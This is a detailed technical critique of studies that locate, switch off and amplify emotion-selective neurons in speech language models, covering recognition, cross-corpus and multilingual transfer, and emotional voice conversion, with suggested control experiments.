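Shifts in preference can be large enough to matter here. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested five audio models, including the three in the recognition study, on happy, sad, angry and neutral speech from two other corpora. They averaged the probability that a model gave each option over a batch of clips, without using the labels, and then added a constant to each option's score to cancel the model's overall preferences. This raised accuracy for every model on both corpora. The largest gain, 13.9 points for Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, was as big as the change from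 switching off 2,652 neurons, though it came from four constants that contain no information about any particular clip. Part of that gain may come from preferences for an option's position, which the shuffling in the recognition study would even out.

### Measurements that would decide it

The heatmaps in the recognition study break the results down by emotion, but each cell again shows a change in recall. A confusion matrix would show how often the model chose each of the five answers for each true emotion. If the anger neurons carry information about angry voices, switching them off should make the model mislabel more angry clips without removing a corresponding number of false "angry" labels. Zhao and colleagues could compute the matrix from the answers they already have, then use it to calculate precision and d′.

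Computing d′ for "angry" against everything else simplifies a task with five possible answers. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* warns about a related shortcut in experiments with three possible answers. Researchers dropped the responses that named the wrong location, which risked wrong estimates of both sensitivity and bias. A model fitted to the full matrix avoids this problem and would also show which answers replace "angry". For example, in one test in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), Gemini-2.5-Flash, given only the audio, labelled 31% of the angry clips as anger and 32% as neutral.

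Another useful comparison would be to subtract a constant from the score of the "angry" option, without changing the neurons, until recall on anger fell by the same 13.5 points. If the confusion matrix then looked the same as after deactivation, there would be no reason to think that the neurons do more than bias the model toward answering "angry".

Peng and Nuchged's method offers a third test. They trained a simple linear classifier to read the emotion from the model's internal state at the position where the model produces its answer. On CREMA-D, Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly 53% of the time, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. So the model can contain much more information about the emotion than its answers show. If such a classifier still recognised anger after deactivation, the neurons would affect how the model turns the information into an answer, not whether the information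 is there.

An unchanged d′ would not show whether switching off the anger neurons made every voice register as less angry or made the model disfavour the answer "angry". Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, point out that a tendency to choose one alternative can come from the evidence itself or from a preference unrelated to it. They separated the two in human subjects by changing which response stood for which percept. A speech experiment could ask whether the speaker is angry, and then whether the speaker is not angry. If all voices register as less angry, "yes" should become rarer for the first question and more common for the second.

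The deactivation results support a limited causal claim, that these neurons affect how often the model gives one particular answer to clips for which that answer is correct. It is still unknown whether they help the model recognize the emotion.

### Amplification

Amplifying the same neurons raised accuracy on their own emotion by 2 to 3 points. The table gives the self-effect and cross-effect as before. The last column gives the change in accuracy over the whole balanced test from amplifying one emotion's neurons for every clip. It can be calculated from the other figures, because a fifth of the clips express that emotion.

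| Model | Mean deviation | Contrastive margin | Whole test, contrastive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +2.48 / −0.25 | +2.73 / −0.60 | +0.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | +2.25 / −0.66 | +1.94 / −0.84 | −0.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +2.97 / −0.36 | +3.35 / −0.72 | +0.1 |

(The paper gives Kimi-Audio's cross-effect for the contrastive margin as −0.39, but its own self–cross gap of 2.78 implies −0.84. A missing minus sign in the MSP-Podcast results would explain the difference.)

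Random sets and sets chosen by firing rate produced no meaningful gain. Sets chosen by firing entropy seemed to work slightly in Audio Flamingo 3, with a gap of 1.36 points. However, the paper reports identical entropy results for that model and Qwen2.5-Omni on MSP-Podcast, so one set of results is probably a copying error.

Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. For Kimi-Audio on MELD, the contrastive margin's gain of 1.4 points means 14 more correct answers out of 1,000.

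The last column matters most for judging what amplification achieves. In the self-effect condition, the experimenter turns up the anger neurons on clips already known to be angry. On a mixed set of clips, the model recognises more of the angry voices but fewer of the others, so it gets about as many right as before. Amplification therefore makes the model answer "angry" more often without making it better at recognising emotions. This is still a form of control, and it is what Zhao and colleagues mean by biasing predictions towards a target emotion.

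### Why deactivation does more

Deactivating the neurons changed accuracy by 12 to 15 points, while amplifying them changed it by only 2 to 3. Most of this difference may come from how large each intervention was, rather than from the neurons being necessary for the answer but having little power to produce it.

Deactivating a neuron sets it to zero, which is equivalent to a gain of −1. If accuracy changed linearly with gain, a gain of 0.25 would have a quarter of the effect of deactivation, in the opposite direction. In the recognition study, the self–cross gaps for amplification are 22% to 27% as large as those for deactivation. The paper doesn't state the gain used for these averages, so readers can't check whether the relationship is linear.

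The follow-up does state its gain, which is 0.5. On the English clips, the self–cross gaps were as follows.

| Model | Deactivation | Amplification, α = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −10.5 | +5.5 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.2 | +5.7 | 0.43 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −7.4 | +4.5 | 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −5.8 | +3.8 | 0.66 |

Turning the neurons up changed their activation half as much as switching them off, and had roughly half the effect. So these figures give little evidence that a change of the same size has less effect when it turns the neurons up than when it turns them down.

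The straight line can't continue for long, though. Deactivation acts on clips the model already gets right, and the experimenters selected the neurons for being active on such clips. To raise recall, amplification has to change the answer on clips the model gets wrong. An angry voice that the model misses may hardly activate the anger neurons, so amplification would have little to multiply. Adding a constant to the gates would affect those clips too, but it would carry the risks of opening closed gates.

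### Set size, gain, examples and layers

Zhao and colleagues varied the settings mainly on Qwen2.5-Omni, using the contrastive margin. Switching off even sets well below the usual size lowered recall mostly on their own emotion. Larger sets did more damage to that emotion but also increasingly harmed the others, so they settled on 0.5%. The ranking evidently puts the more specific neurons first. The 0.5% cutoff is also a compromise made for the experiment, not a natural boundary in the model between emotion neurons and the rest.

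The gain behaves similarly. On MELD, small gains helped almost only the target emotion, while larger ones helped it more but also slightly changed the results for other emotions. Control requires, among other things, that a stronger intervention have a larger effect, and both set size and gain meet this requirement over the range studied.

A few examples are enough to find the neurons. On MSP-Podcast, the effects levelled off quickly as the number of correctly labelled clips per emotion grew, and the multilingual study by Zhao and colleagues found little change beyond about 50. The sets are therefore unlikely to come from sampling noise. But 50 clips would also give stable results if the neurons responded to a feature that marks anger only in one corpus, such as a loud microphone. However, sets chosen on one corpus partly keep their effect on another.

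On MSP-Podcast, the emotion neurons cluster in the decoder's first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22 (counting from 0), with few in layers 15 to 18. The neurons for neutral follow a different pattern. Neurons in the first layer act on audio vectors that the decoder has hardly processed, so they may well respond to simple properties of the sound, while those in later layers could be closer to the choice of an answer. The distribution alone can't confirm this, because it shows where the selectors find neurons, not which of them cause the effect. One way to test it would be to switch off one cluster at a time and measure d′ as well as recall.

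### Amplifying without a chosen emotion

Amplifying emotion neurons can help a model recognise emotions only if it works when the correct emotion isn't known in advance. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of amplifying neurons without that information.

- **2-Pass** runs the model once, takes its answer, amplifies that emotion's neurons and runs the model again. The second answer counts.
- **Mix** computes the average gate activation of each emotion's set at each layer. It converts the five averages into weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for more active sets, and multiplies the gain for each set by its weight.
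- **Union** amplifies the neurons of all five emotions by the same amount.

The table shows the change in overall accuracy, averaged over the three corpora, at a gain of 1, the highest gain reported for these methods.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Random set | 2-Pass | Mix | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.2% | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 56.6% | −0.6 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
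| Audio Flamingo 3 | 53.6% | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

The improvements are within the range that random sets of neurons can produce. On IEMOCAP, amplifying random neurons raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy by 1.6 points at a gain of 0.3 and lowered it by 1.2 at a gain of 1. Union produced the largest improvements, raising Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by 2.1 points on both IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, but it lowered that model's accuracy by 1.1 points on MELD.

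The 2-Pass results show that amplifying an emotion's neurons can push the model away from that emotion. If amplification always pushed the model towards the emotion, the second answer would match the first and accuracy wouldn't change. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP fell from 64.6% to 62.0% at a gain of only 0.1, and to 60.6% at a gain of 1. With 1,000 test clips, at least 40 correct answers became wrong at the higher gain, each after the neurons for the correctly named emotion were amplified. The average improvement from targeted amplification doesn't show these reversals, and anyone who wants to use the neurons as a control would need to know how common they are.

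Mix is probably closer to Union than its design suggests. If the five sets have similar average activations, each gets a weight of about 0.2, so Mix with a gain of 1 does roughly what Union does with a gain of 0.2. The averages depend on the neurons in each set as well as on the clip, so a set that is always fairly active will get a large weight whatever emotion the voice expresses, unless someone first subtracts its usual level.

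Zhao and colleagues take the weak results as a hint that the neurons for different emotions interfere with one another. They may be right, but the results of targeted amplification suggest a simpler explanation. Amplifying one emotion's neurons reduces errors on that emotion but adds errors on the others, so there was little overall improvement for a method without the emotion labels to reproduce. To test for interference directly, they would have to amplify two emotions' neurons together and compare the result with the effect of amplifying each set alone. They leave this to future work.

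## What the selected neurons track: voice, words, language or corpus

Switching off the anger neurons makes a model answer "angry" less often, but this doesn't show what makes those neurons fire. They could respond to a tense voice, angry words, one actor who plays most of the angry scenes, or the sound of a particular studio, since any of these can accompany the label "angry" in a collection of recordings. Neurons that track angry words won't help the model recognize anger when someone says "It's eleven o'clock" in a rage.

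### Words or tone of voice

Angry people tend to use angry words, so a model can label many clips correctly from the words alone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* introduces LISTEN, a benchmark that tests how much audio-language models rely on the words. It presents the same material as a written transcript, as a recording, or as both. Some of the material comes from corpora in which words and voice broadly agree, including IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast. In other parts, actors speak neutral sentences in various emotions, speakers are sarcastic, or the clip contains only sounds such as laughter and sighs.

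The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in percent. The last column gives the accuracy it would have had on the recordings if it had given the same mix of answers at random.

| Material | Transcript only | Recording only | Both | Same answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and voice agree | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 14.1 |
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 85.4 | 34.0 | 19.8 | 10.9 |
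| Sarcasm | 34.0 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 29.5 |
| Laughter, sighs | none | 22.7 | none | 11.4 |

(The 85.4% only means that the model usually calls a neutral sentence neutral, which is the right answer when there is no recording.)

Qwen2.5-Omni does as well from transcripts as from recordings on the kind of clip that the speech studies use to select neurons. Gemini 2.5 Pro also does about equally well, scoring 38.8% from transcripts and 37.6% from recordings. So Qwen2.5-Omni could have reached many of its correct answers through the words, and the neurons selected from those answers could track the words rather than the voice.

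In the second row, where the sentence is emotionally neutral, the model is still right three times as often as chance, so it doesn't rely on words alone. The paper concludes that current models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen", which is too strong for Qwen2.5-Omni when it has only the recording. The conclusion fits better when the model also sees the transcript, since a neutral transcript cuts its accuracy on emotional voices from 34.0% to 19.8%.

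In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) paired recordings with false written claims about the speaker's emotion, gender or sincerity. On average, the models followed the text on 78% of these items. Qwen2-Audio, an earlier relative of Qwen2.5-Omni, followed the text on almost all of the emotion items, although it could name the emotion from the recording alone 54% of the time, choosing from eight options.

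In Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the audio encoder without error from layer 13 onwards, and the information was still present at the decoder's input. Gender is easier to identify than emotion, so this doesn't show how much emotional information reaches the decoder. Making the audio vectors up to five times larger still didn't make the model follow the voice, and at the largest setting its score on a check of general ability fell from 100% to 10%.

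Blocking attention to the text worked better. Banerjee and colleagues stopped every position after the false claim from attending to it, which raised the share of answers that matched the emotion in the voice from 0% to 53% but lowered accuracy on items where text and voice agreed from 100% to 37%. Stopping only the answer position from attending to the claim changed nothing, evidently because the model had already copied the claim into the tokens of the question and the options.

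Firing rates are harder to interpret once information has spread into the prompt's tokens, because a neuron that fires there could be responding to that information or to the prompt itself. This problem mainly affects the recognition study, because its firing counts probably include the prompt, while the multilingual study excluded it.

The 78% figure doesn't apply directly to speech emotion recognition, because the false claims were in writing and the recognition task supplies no transcript. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, studied naturally occurring disagreement between spoken words and the voice. They scored both on how pleasant, how aroused and how dominant the speaker seems. They scored the words by averaging published ratings of each word, and the voice with a neural network trained to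 estimate the same three values. They then converted the distance between the two sets of scores into a probability that words and voice disagree, which correlated at 0.65 with human judgements.

In all three corpora tested, including MELD, models that heard the audio made more mistakes when words and voice disagreed. The recognition study selects neurons only from correct answers, so its MELD clips probably over-represent those in which words and voice agree. Neurons for words and neurons for tone are hardest to tell apart on such clips.

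Clips whose words give little clue to the speaker's emotion could help test whether the neurons track words. In the MELD test set, 536 of 2,610 utterances contain no word with a published emotion rating, often because they are as short as "Okay." or "What?" If switching off the anger neurons lowers recall as much on these clips as on the others, the neurons are unlikely to depend on angry words.

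### An experiment to separate the two

A direct test needs clips in which words and tone vary independently. CREMA-D is suitable, because its 91 actors speak 12 fixed sentences in six emotions, so the words can't produce a difference in firing rate between anger and sadness. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Select one set of anger neurons from CREMA-D and another from written transcripts of emotional sentences, with no audio.
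2. Also take the existing set, selected from natural clips in MSP-Podcast.
3. Switch off each set in turn on neutral sentences in an angry voice, on angry sentences in a flat synthetic voice, and on angry sentences in writing.

The expected effect on the answer "angry" depends on what the neurons respond to.

| The neurons respond to | Neutral words, angry voice | Angry words, flat voice | Angry words in writing |
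|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | less often | no change | no change |
| Words | no change | less often | less often |
| The model's own conclusion that the answer is "angry" | less often | less often | less often |

Neurons of the last kind would be more closely related to the model's answer than to the sound of the clip. The speech studies can't rule them out, because they select neurons using only clips that the model gets right.

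Natural recordings can also be altered to separate the voice from the words. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) describes earlier work that either removed the high frequencies, which made the words unintelligible but kept the melody of the voice, or flattened pitch and loudness to keep only the words. Models did reasonably well with the melody alone but relied mostly on the words when they were available. However, altered audio sounds odd, so models could fail because of the distortion rather than the missing cue. Experimenters should therefore compare emotions only within one format, and not compare filtered anger with natural sadness, for example.

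The multilingual study already contains something close to the first column of the table. In its German and French corpora, EmoDB and CaFE, actors speak the same few sentences in every emotion. When Zhao and colleagues switched off neurons selected from English podcasts, the self–cross gap on these two corpora was between −2.4 and −9.9 points, depending on the model and the corpus. This effect could come from neurons for tone or neurons for the answer, but not from neurons that respond only to angry English words.

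### Speakers

Zhao and colleagues don't mention using different speakers for the selection and test clips in the recognition study. IEMOCAP has ten actors and MELD comes from the series *Friends*, so the same voices very likely appear in both sets. If one actor supplied half of the angry clips, a neuron that responds to her voice would have a high firing rate for anger, and switching it off might lower recall on anger in the test set too. If Qwen2.5-Omni resembles Qwen2-Audio, it has the information to distinguish speakers, at least by gender.

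Controlling for the speaker would take little extra work. The experimenters could select neurons using clips from five of the IEMOCAP actors and test on the other five, or use the same number of clips per emotion from each actor. Testing on a different corpus also helps, because all the speakers are new, but it doesn't remove a bias that both corpora share, such as women supplying more of the angry clips than men.

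### From one corpus to another

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni and the contrastive margin to select neurons on one of three corpora (IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast) and switch them off on another. In all six directions, switching off the neurons still tended to hurt performance most on the emotion they were selected for. The effect varied in strength, and for some pairs of corpora it was stronger in one direction than the other.

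This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond only to the actors, microphones or scripts of one corpus. But all three corpora are in English, and angry people on a podcast may use much the same words as angry characters in a sitcom, so neurons that respond to words could also transfer. Neurons that respond to the answer "angry" should transfer to any corpus, because the question always includes that word as an option.

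Neutral transferred worst, often with a small effect or with more damage to another emotion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise neutral speech by the absence of evidence for other emotions, or by dataset-dependent habits, rather than through one set of neurons that works across datasets. The available labels also differ. IEMOCAP has frustration where the other two corpora have surprise, so a slightly tense voice that might be labelled frustrated in IEMOCAP may be labelled neutral in the others.

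The selector may add to the problem. Many properties of a voice run along a scale, such as from quiet to loud or from slow to fast, and neutral speech tends to be in the middle. A neuron that follows only loudness fires most on the loudest clips, so the contrastive margin assigns it to anger if the angry clips are the loudest. A neuron that follows quietness usually goes to sadness. It goes to neutral only if the neutral clips are the quietest in that corpus, as they might be if the sad ones contain sobbing, and the order may differ in another corpus.

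### Neurons from twelve languages

In their multilingual study, Zhao and colleagues gave four models clips of anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral speech in 12 languages. They used eight of the languages to select neurons: Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu. For each emotion in each of these languages, they took up to 50 correctly labelled clips and selected the top 0.5% of neurons by contrastive margin. They used French, German, Persian and Russian only for testing.

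The sets for the same emotion in different languages had little in common. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was mostly below 0.10 and never much above 0.15. In Qwen2.5-Omni, where each set has 2,652 neurons, a similarity of 0.10 means that two sets share about 480 neurons, or 18% of each, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Correlations between the full rankings were weak in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25, but reached about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o.

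This comparison doesn't establish that each language has its own emotion neurons, because it lacks a baseline. The baseline would be the overlap between two sets selected from different clips of the same language. In the conversion study, sets for the same language and the same model overlapped by only 21% when the judge of success changed. Part of the difference between languages could therefore come from a ranking whose top neurons change easily.

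### Three ways to combine the languages

To find neurons that work across languages, Zhao and colleagues combined the evidence from the eight selection languages in three ways. For two of them, they first put the scores on a common scale. If s(ℓ, e) is a neuron's margin for emotion e in language ℓ, then

z(ℓ, e) = (s(ℓ, e) − mean(ℓ)) / sd(ℓ)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all neurons and emotions in that language.

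Overlap fusion uses the neuron's worst language, and also requires the neuron to prefer the same emotion in all of them:

score = min over ℓ of z(ℓ, e)

Joint fusion pools the counts before any scoring, as if the eight languages were one corpus, then computes the contrastive margin from the pooled firing rates:

P(e) = Σ K(ℓ, e) / Σ T(ℓ, e)

Consistency-regularised fusion takes the average over languages and subtracts a penalty for variation between them:

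score = mean of z(ℓ, e) − λ · sd of z(ℓ, e)

Suppose one neuron scores 6, 6 and 0 in three languages, and another scores 3 in each. Overlap fusion gives them 0 and 3, so the steady neuron ranks higher. Their averages are 4 and 3, and their standard deviations are about 2.8 and 0. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the average gives 1.2 and 3 when λ = 1, so the steady neuron still ranks higher. When λ = 0.3, the scores are 3.2 and 3, and the uneven neuron ranks higher.

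The study uses λ = 0.3, so consistency has little weight in the selection, despite the method's name. The effects were strongest with small penalties, fell sharply beyond λ = 1, and were close to those of random neurons at about λ = 3. Zhao and colleagues reasonably explain that they judge a set of neurons by its average effect across languages, which the average score predicts best. A large penalty also favours neurons that are weak everywhere, because their scores have little room to vary. They looked at the results for all 12 languages when choosing 0.3, so the four held-out languages influenced the method, though probably not much.

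### How much of the firing pattern the languages share

To measure what the languages have in common, the study splits each neuron's firing rate into parts:

P(ℓ, e) = m + u(ℓ) + b(e) + γ(ℓ, e) + noise

Here m is the neuron's overall average, u(ℓ) is how much more or less it fires in one language regardless of emotion, and b(e) is its response to an emotion averaged over languages. The interaction γ(ℓ, e) is the part of its response specific to one emotion in one language. Three invented neurons, with two languages and two emotions, illustrate this.

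| Invented neuron | English: anger, sadness | Urdu: anger, sadness | b(anger) | γ(English, anger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers anger in both | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Prefers anger only in English | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prefers anger in English, sadness in Urdu | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

The language-invariant share compares the variance of the two parts that involve emotion:

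share = var(b) / (var(b) + var(γ))

The measure is 1 if a neuron's response to emotion is the same in every language. Zhao and colleagues computed it for the 0.5% of neurons with the largest margins in the pooled data, after correcting for sampling noise.

| Model | Language-invariant share |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.59 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.52 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.30 |

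With eight languages, a neuron that responds to its emotion equally in five of them and not at all in the other three has a share of roughly 0.59. A share of 0.30 corresponds to between two and three languages. Real neurons respond less evenly, so these counts are only a rough guide to the scale.

The noise correction is probably too small. Its formula, P(1 − P)/T, treats every token position as an independent observation, but positions within one clip resemble one another because they share a speaker and a sentence. If a clip has 75 positions and the correlation between them is only 0.05, the true sampling variance is 1 + 74 × 0.05 = 4.7 times what the formula gives. Under the study's correction, noise accounts for 13% to 22% of the apparent interaction. At 4.7 times that, it would account for at least 60% and possibly all of it, and the languages would share much more than the table suggests.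 Resampling whole clips instead of positions would give a safer estimate.

Across emotions, the average share is highest for neutral (0.52) and fear (0.50), and lower for anger and sadness (both 0.43) and happiness (0.41). Switching neurons off has the largest effects for the three emotions with the lowest shares. Zhao and colleagues explain this by how well the models recognise each emotion before any neurons are switched off. MiniCPM-o, for example, labels only 0.8% of fearful clips correctly, so its accuracy on fear can barely fall. Three of the four models also answer "neutral" by default, and switching off neurons that respond to neutral speech doesn't necessarily change that.

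That explanation doesn't account for the poor transfer of neutral between the English corpora, because that test used Qwen2.5-Omni, which doesn't have that tendency. It labels only 21% of neutral clips correctly on average.

### What the neurons do in other languages

The next table shows the self–cross gaps on the four languages not used in selection. The first number in each cell is for deactivation and the second is for amplification with a gain of 0.5. The table also includes the best-performing single-language set for comparison. This favours the single-language sets, because nobody could know in advance which of the eight would perform best.

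| Model | Best single-language set | Overlap | Joint | Consistency-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.6 / +2.7 (English) | −8.9 / +1.5 | −9.6 / +3.8 | −9.9 / +4.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | −15.0 / +5.2 (Urdu) | −7.7 / +3.4 | −17.6 / +6.3 | −19.3 / +6.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −9.5 / +5.5 (Mandarin) | −5.4 / +2.7 | −7.6 / +3.9 | −9.5 / +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.8 (English) / +4.0 (Mandarin) | +0.4 / +0.3 | −6.3 / +3.6 | −7.9 / +3.6 |

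Consistency-regularised fusion does best in most cases. Its advantage is large in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, but negligible for deactivation in MiniCPM-o. The eightfold increase in clips doesn't fully explain the advantage, because adding clips beyond about 50 per emotion made little difference within English or Mandarin. Averaging over corpora seems to remove neurons that respond to quirks of a single corpus. Joint fusion does almost the same thing. In the two models with complete data, sets selected from m + b alone had a Jaccard similarity of 0.98 with the joint sets.

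Qwen2.5-Omni is the exception for amplification, because its Mandarin set beats the fused one, 3.97 points to 3.64. Zhao and colleagues connect this with the model's low invariant share, which leaves less for fusion to select. They rightly don't treat the share as a predictor, since MiniCPM-o has the highest share and gains very little from fusion under deactivation. The difference of a third of a point is also small compared with the variation between languages, so the exception may mean nothing.

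Among the single-language sets, the English neurons did more damage in Arabic than the Arabic neurons did, in all four models. If the models had separate emotion neurons for each language, the Arabic set should have done the most. In Kimi-Audio, the gap on Arabic clips was −6.5 with the Arabic neurons and −16.0 with the English ones. The English set also did more damage in Polish than the Polish set in all four models. A shortage of correctly recognised clips may partly explain the Polish result, since Audio Flamingo 3 recognised only 11% of angry clips and 3% of fearful ones. It can't be the main reason for Kimi-Audio's result in Arabic, where recall was at least 46% for every emotion except fear.

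So two sets can share few neurons and still have similar effects. The few shared neurons may cause most of the effect, or different neurons may push the model towards the same answer. Switching off only the shared neurons, and then only the unshared ones, would distinguish these explanations.

As with the English corpora, transfer doesn't prove that the neurons respond to a universal sound of anger. The prompt was always in English, so neurons that push the model towards the English word "anger" would work in all 12 languages. Excluding the prompt from the firing counts makes such neurons less likely to be selected, but they could still be selected if the model starts to form its answer while processing the audio.

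Other work on transfer between languages is less encouraging. According to Zhao and colleagues, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever found in *Lost in Activations* (2026) that neurons correlated with emotion in one language often fail to generalise to others in multilingual encoders, which turn an input into vectors without generating a reply. They also cite *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), by Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, as evidence that whether steering transfers between languages is still disputed. That study is about syllogisms, which can be solved from the words alone, so it has little bearing on tone of voice.

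### Language or corpus

Each language in the multilingual study comes from a single corpus: English from podcasts, Persian from ShEMO and German from EmoDB. The corpora differ in their speakers, microphones and way of eliciting emotion. When a neuron responds to anger in English but not in German, the cause could be the language, or equally the difference between people talking on a podcast and actors reading set sentences. The study calls this part of the firing pattern language-specific, but it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the corpus.

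Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for signs of it. The interaction terms of two languages were at least as similar when their corpora were both acted or both natural as when the languages were related. They also found that removing any one selection language weakened the fused set somewhat, and that low-resource languages such as Amharic and Urdu contributed evidence of their own. For the same reason, they attribute this contribution to the corpora and don't claim a pattern of transfer between languages.

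To fix this, they propose including at least one language with both an acted and a natural corpus. The recognition study has already recorded neurons on three English corpora, two scripted or acted and one natural, and all three include anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. Anyone with those firing rates could run the same decomposition with corpora in place of languages. If the share that Qwen2.5-Omni's neurons have in common across IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast is also about 0.30, differences between corpora would be enough to explain the multilingual result. If it is much higher, language probably matters as well.

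## Amplifying neurons to control emotional speech

In the recognition task, amplifying the anger neurons mostly makes a model answer "angry" more often. Voice conversion is the harder test, because the model has to sound angry itself. To show that a set of neurons is a control interface for a model's voice, researchers would need evidence of six things:

1. The response is graded. A small gain makes the voice slightly angrier, and a larger gain makes it angrier still.
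2. It is specific. Turning up the anger neurons doesn't make the voice sadder or more surprised.
3. The side effects are tolerable. The words stay the same and the speech still sounds natural.
4. It works on single recordings, and doesn't just raise an average while making many of them worse.
5. It transfers to new speakers and sentences, and the method works in more than one model.
6. Sets combine predictably. Turning up happiness and surprise together gives a happy surprise.

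The conversion study by Zhao and colleagues, from March 2026, has some evidence on all of these except the last.

### Ten speakers and two judges

Zhao and colleagues used the ten English speakers in the Emotional Speech Database, each of whom recorded 350 sentences in five emotions. They asked three models (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio) to convert the neutral recordings to each of the other four emotions. They selected neurons using 1,200 recordings from six of the speakers and tested them on 1,500 other recordings, so each test figure for one emotion is based on 1,500 attempts.

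Zhao and colleagues used two models to classify the emotion. The first, emotion2vec+large, relies mainly on the sound, and it correctly classified 97.6% of 500 human recordings from the same database. The second, Qwen3-Omni-30B, also uses the meaning of the words, and they added it to check whether emotional wording affects the classification. They measured changes to the words with the word error rate, and sound quality with UTMOS, which predicts how listeners would rate the speech's naturalness from 1 to 5.

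The table shows how the models did before any intervention. The first number in each pair is the percentage of attempts in which emotion2vec+large detected the requested emotion, and the second is the percentage in which Qwen3-Omni-30B detected it.

| Model | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprise | Average | Word error rate | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.13 / 10.93 | 45.40 / 10.13 | 52.20 / 21.60 | 2.67 / 5.07 | 25.1 / 11.9 | 19.00 | 4.00 |
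| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.73 / 12.93 | 2.13 / 5.33 | 2.33 / 9.80 | 0.07 / 3.47 | 2.1 / 7.9 | 2.95 | 4.26 |
| Kimi-Audio | 10.60 / 16.00 | 39.60 / 7.87 | 42.89 / 31.93 | 7.13 / 6.67 | 25.1 / 15.6 | 2.82 | 3.18 |

(The paper prints 15.62 and 7.13 as Kimi-Audio's averages, but its own figures for the four emotions average 25.06 and 15.62. The second judge's average seems to have slipped into the first judge's place.)

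The corrected averages don't support the trade-off Zhao and colleagues see between strong emotion and faithful wording. Kimi-Audio matches Qwen2.5-Omni on emotion under the first judge and beats it under the second, yet makes about a seventh as many word errors.

The two judges often disagree. Of Qwen2.5-Omni's 1,500 attempts at happy speech, emotion2vec+large labeled 681 as happy and Qwen3-Omni-30B labeled 152. Judges that are highly accurate on human speakers can evidently still disagree about what counts as happy in a model's milder voice, so a result is much more convincing when both agree.

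### Doubling the selected neurons

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues amplified 0.5% of the neurons with a gain of 1, which doubles their gate activations. The table gives the self-effect and cross-effect, measured here as the percentage-point change in how often the voice matches the requested emotion. The emotion2vec+large figure again comes first.

| Model and selector | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Change in word error rate |
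|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, contrastive margin | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +10.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, mean deviation | +2.62 / +2.82 | +0.81 / +0.05 | +5.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, firing entropy | +1.82 / +1.07 | +2.21 / +1.83 | +15.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, firing rate | −2.15 / +0.04 | −1.89 / +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, random | +0.52 / +0.01 | none | +3.54 |
| MiniCPM-o, contrastive margin | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | 0.00 |
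| MiniCPM-o, random | −0.05 / +0.14 | none | +0.19 |
| Kimi-Audio, contrastive margin | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | +1.92 |
| Kimi-Audio, random | −0.76 / −0.12 | none | +0.90 |

The contrastive margin works on Qwen2.5-Omni under both judges, but the effect is small. Over the 6,000 attempts at four emotions, it adds roughly 256 matches under the first judge and 216 under the second. The entropy sets' self-effect alone would look like a modest success, but neurons selected for the wrong emotion helped slightly more, which is why the cross-effect matters.

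Amplifying neurons chosen by contrastive margin had almost no effect on MiniCPM-o. Amplification can change this model's output, since doubling the activations of neurons chosen by firing rate raised its word error rate from 2.95% to 8.98%, but this did not improve the emotion. The multilingual recognition study found that MiniCPM-o also has neurons that affect how it labels other people's emotions, so it may recognize emotion using neurons that have little influence on the speech it generates.

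Text models show a similar split between detection and control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal state that separates made-up names from real ones without error, but pushing the state along it barely changes whether the model responds that it doesn't know. A different direction does make the model refuse, but it detects made-up names poorly.

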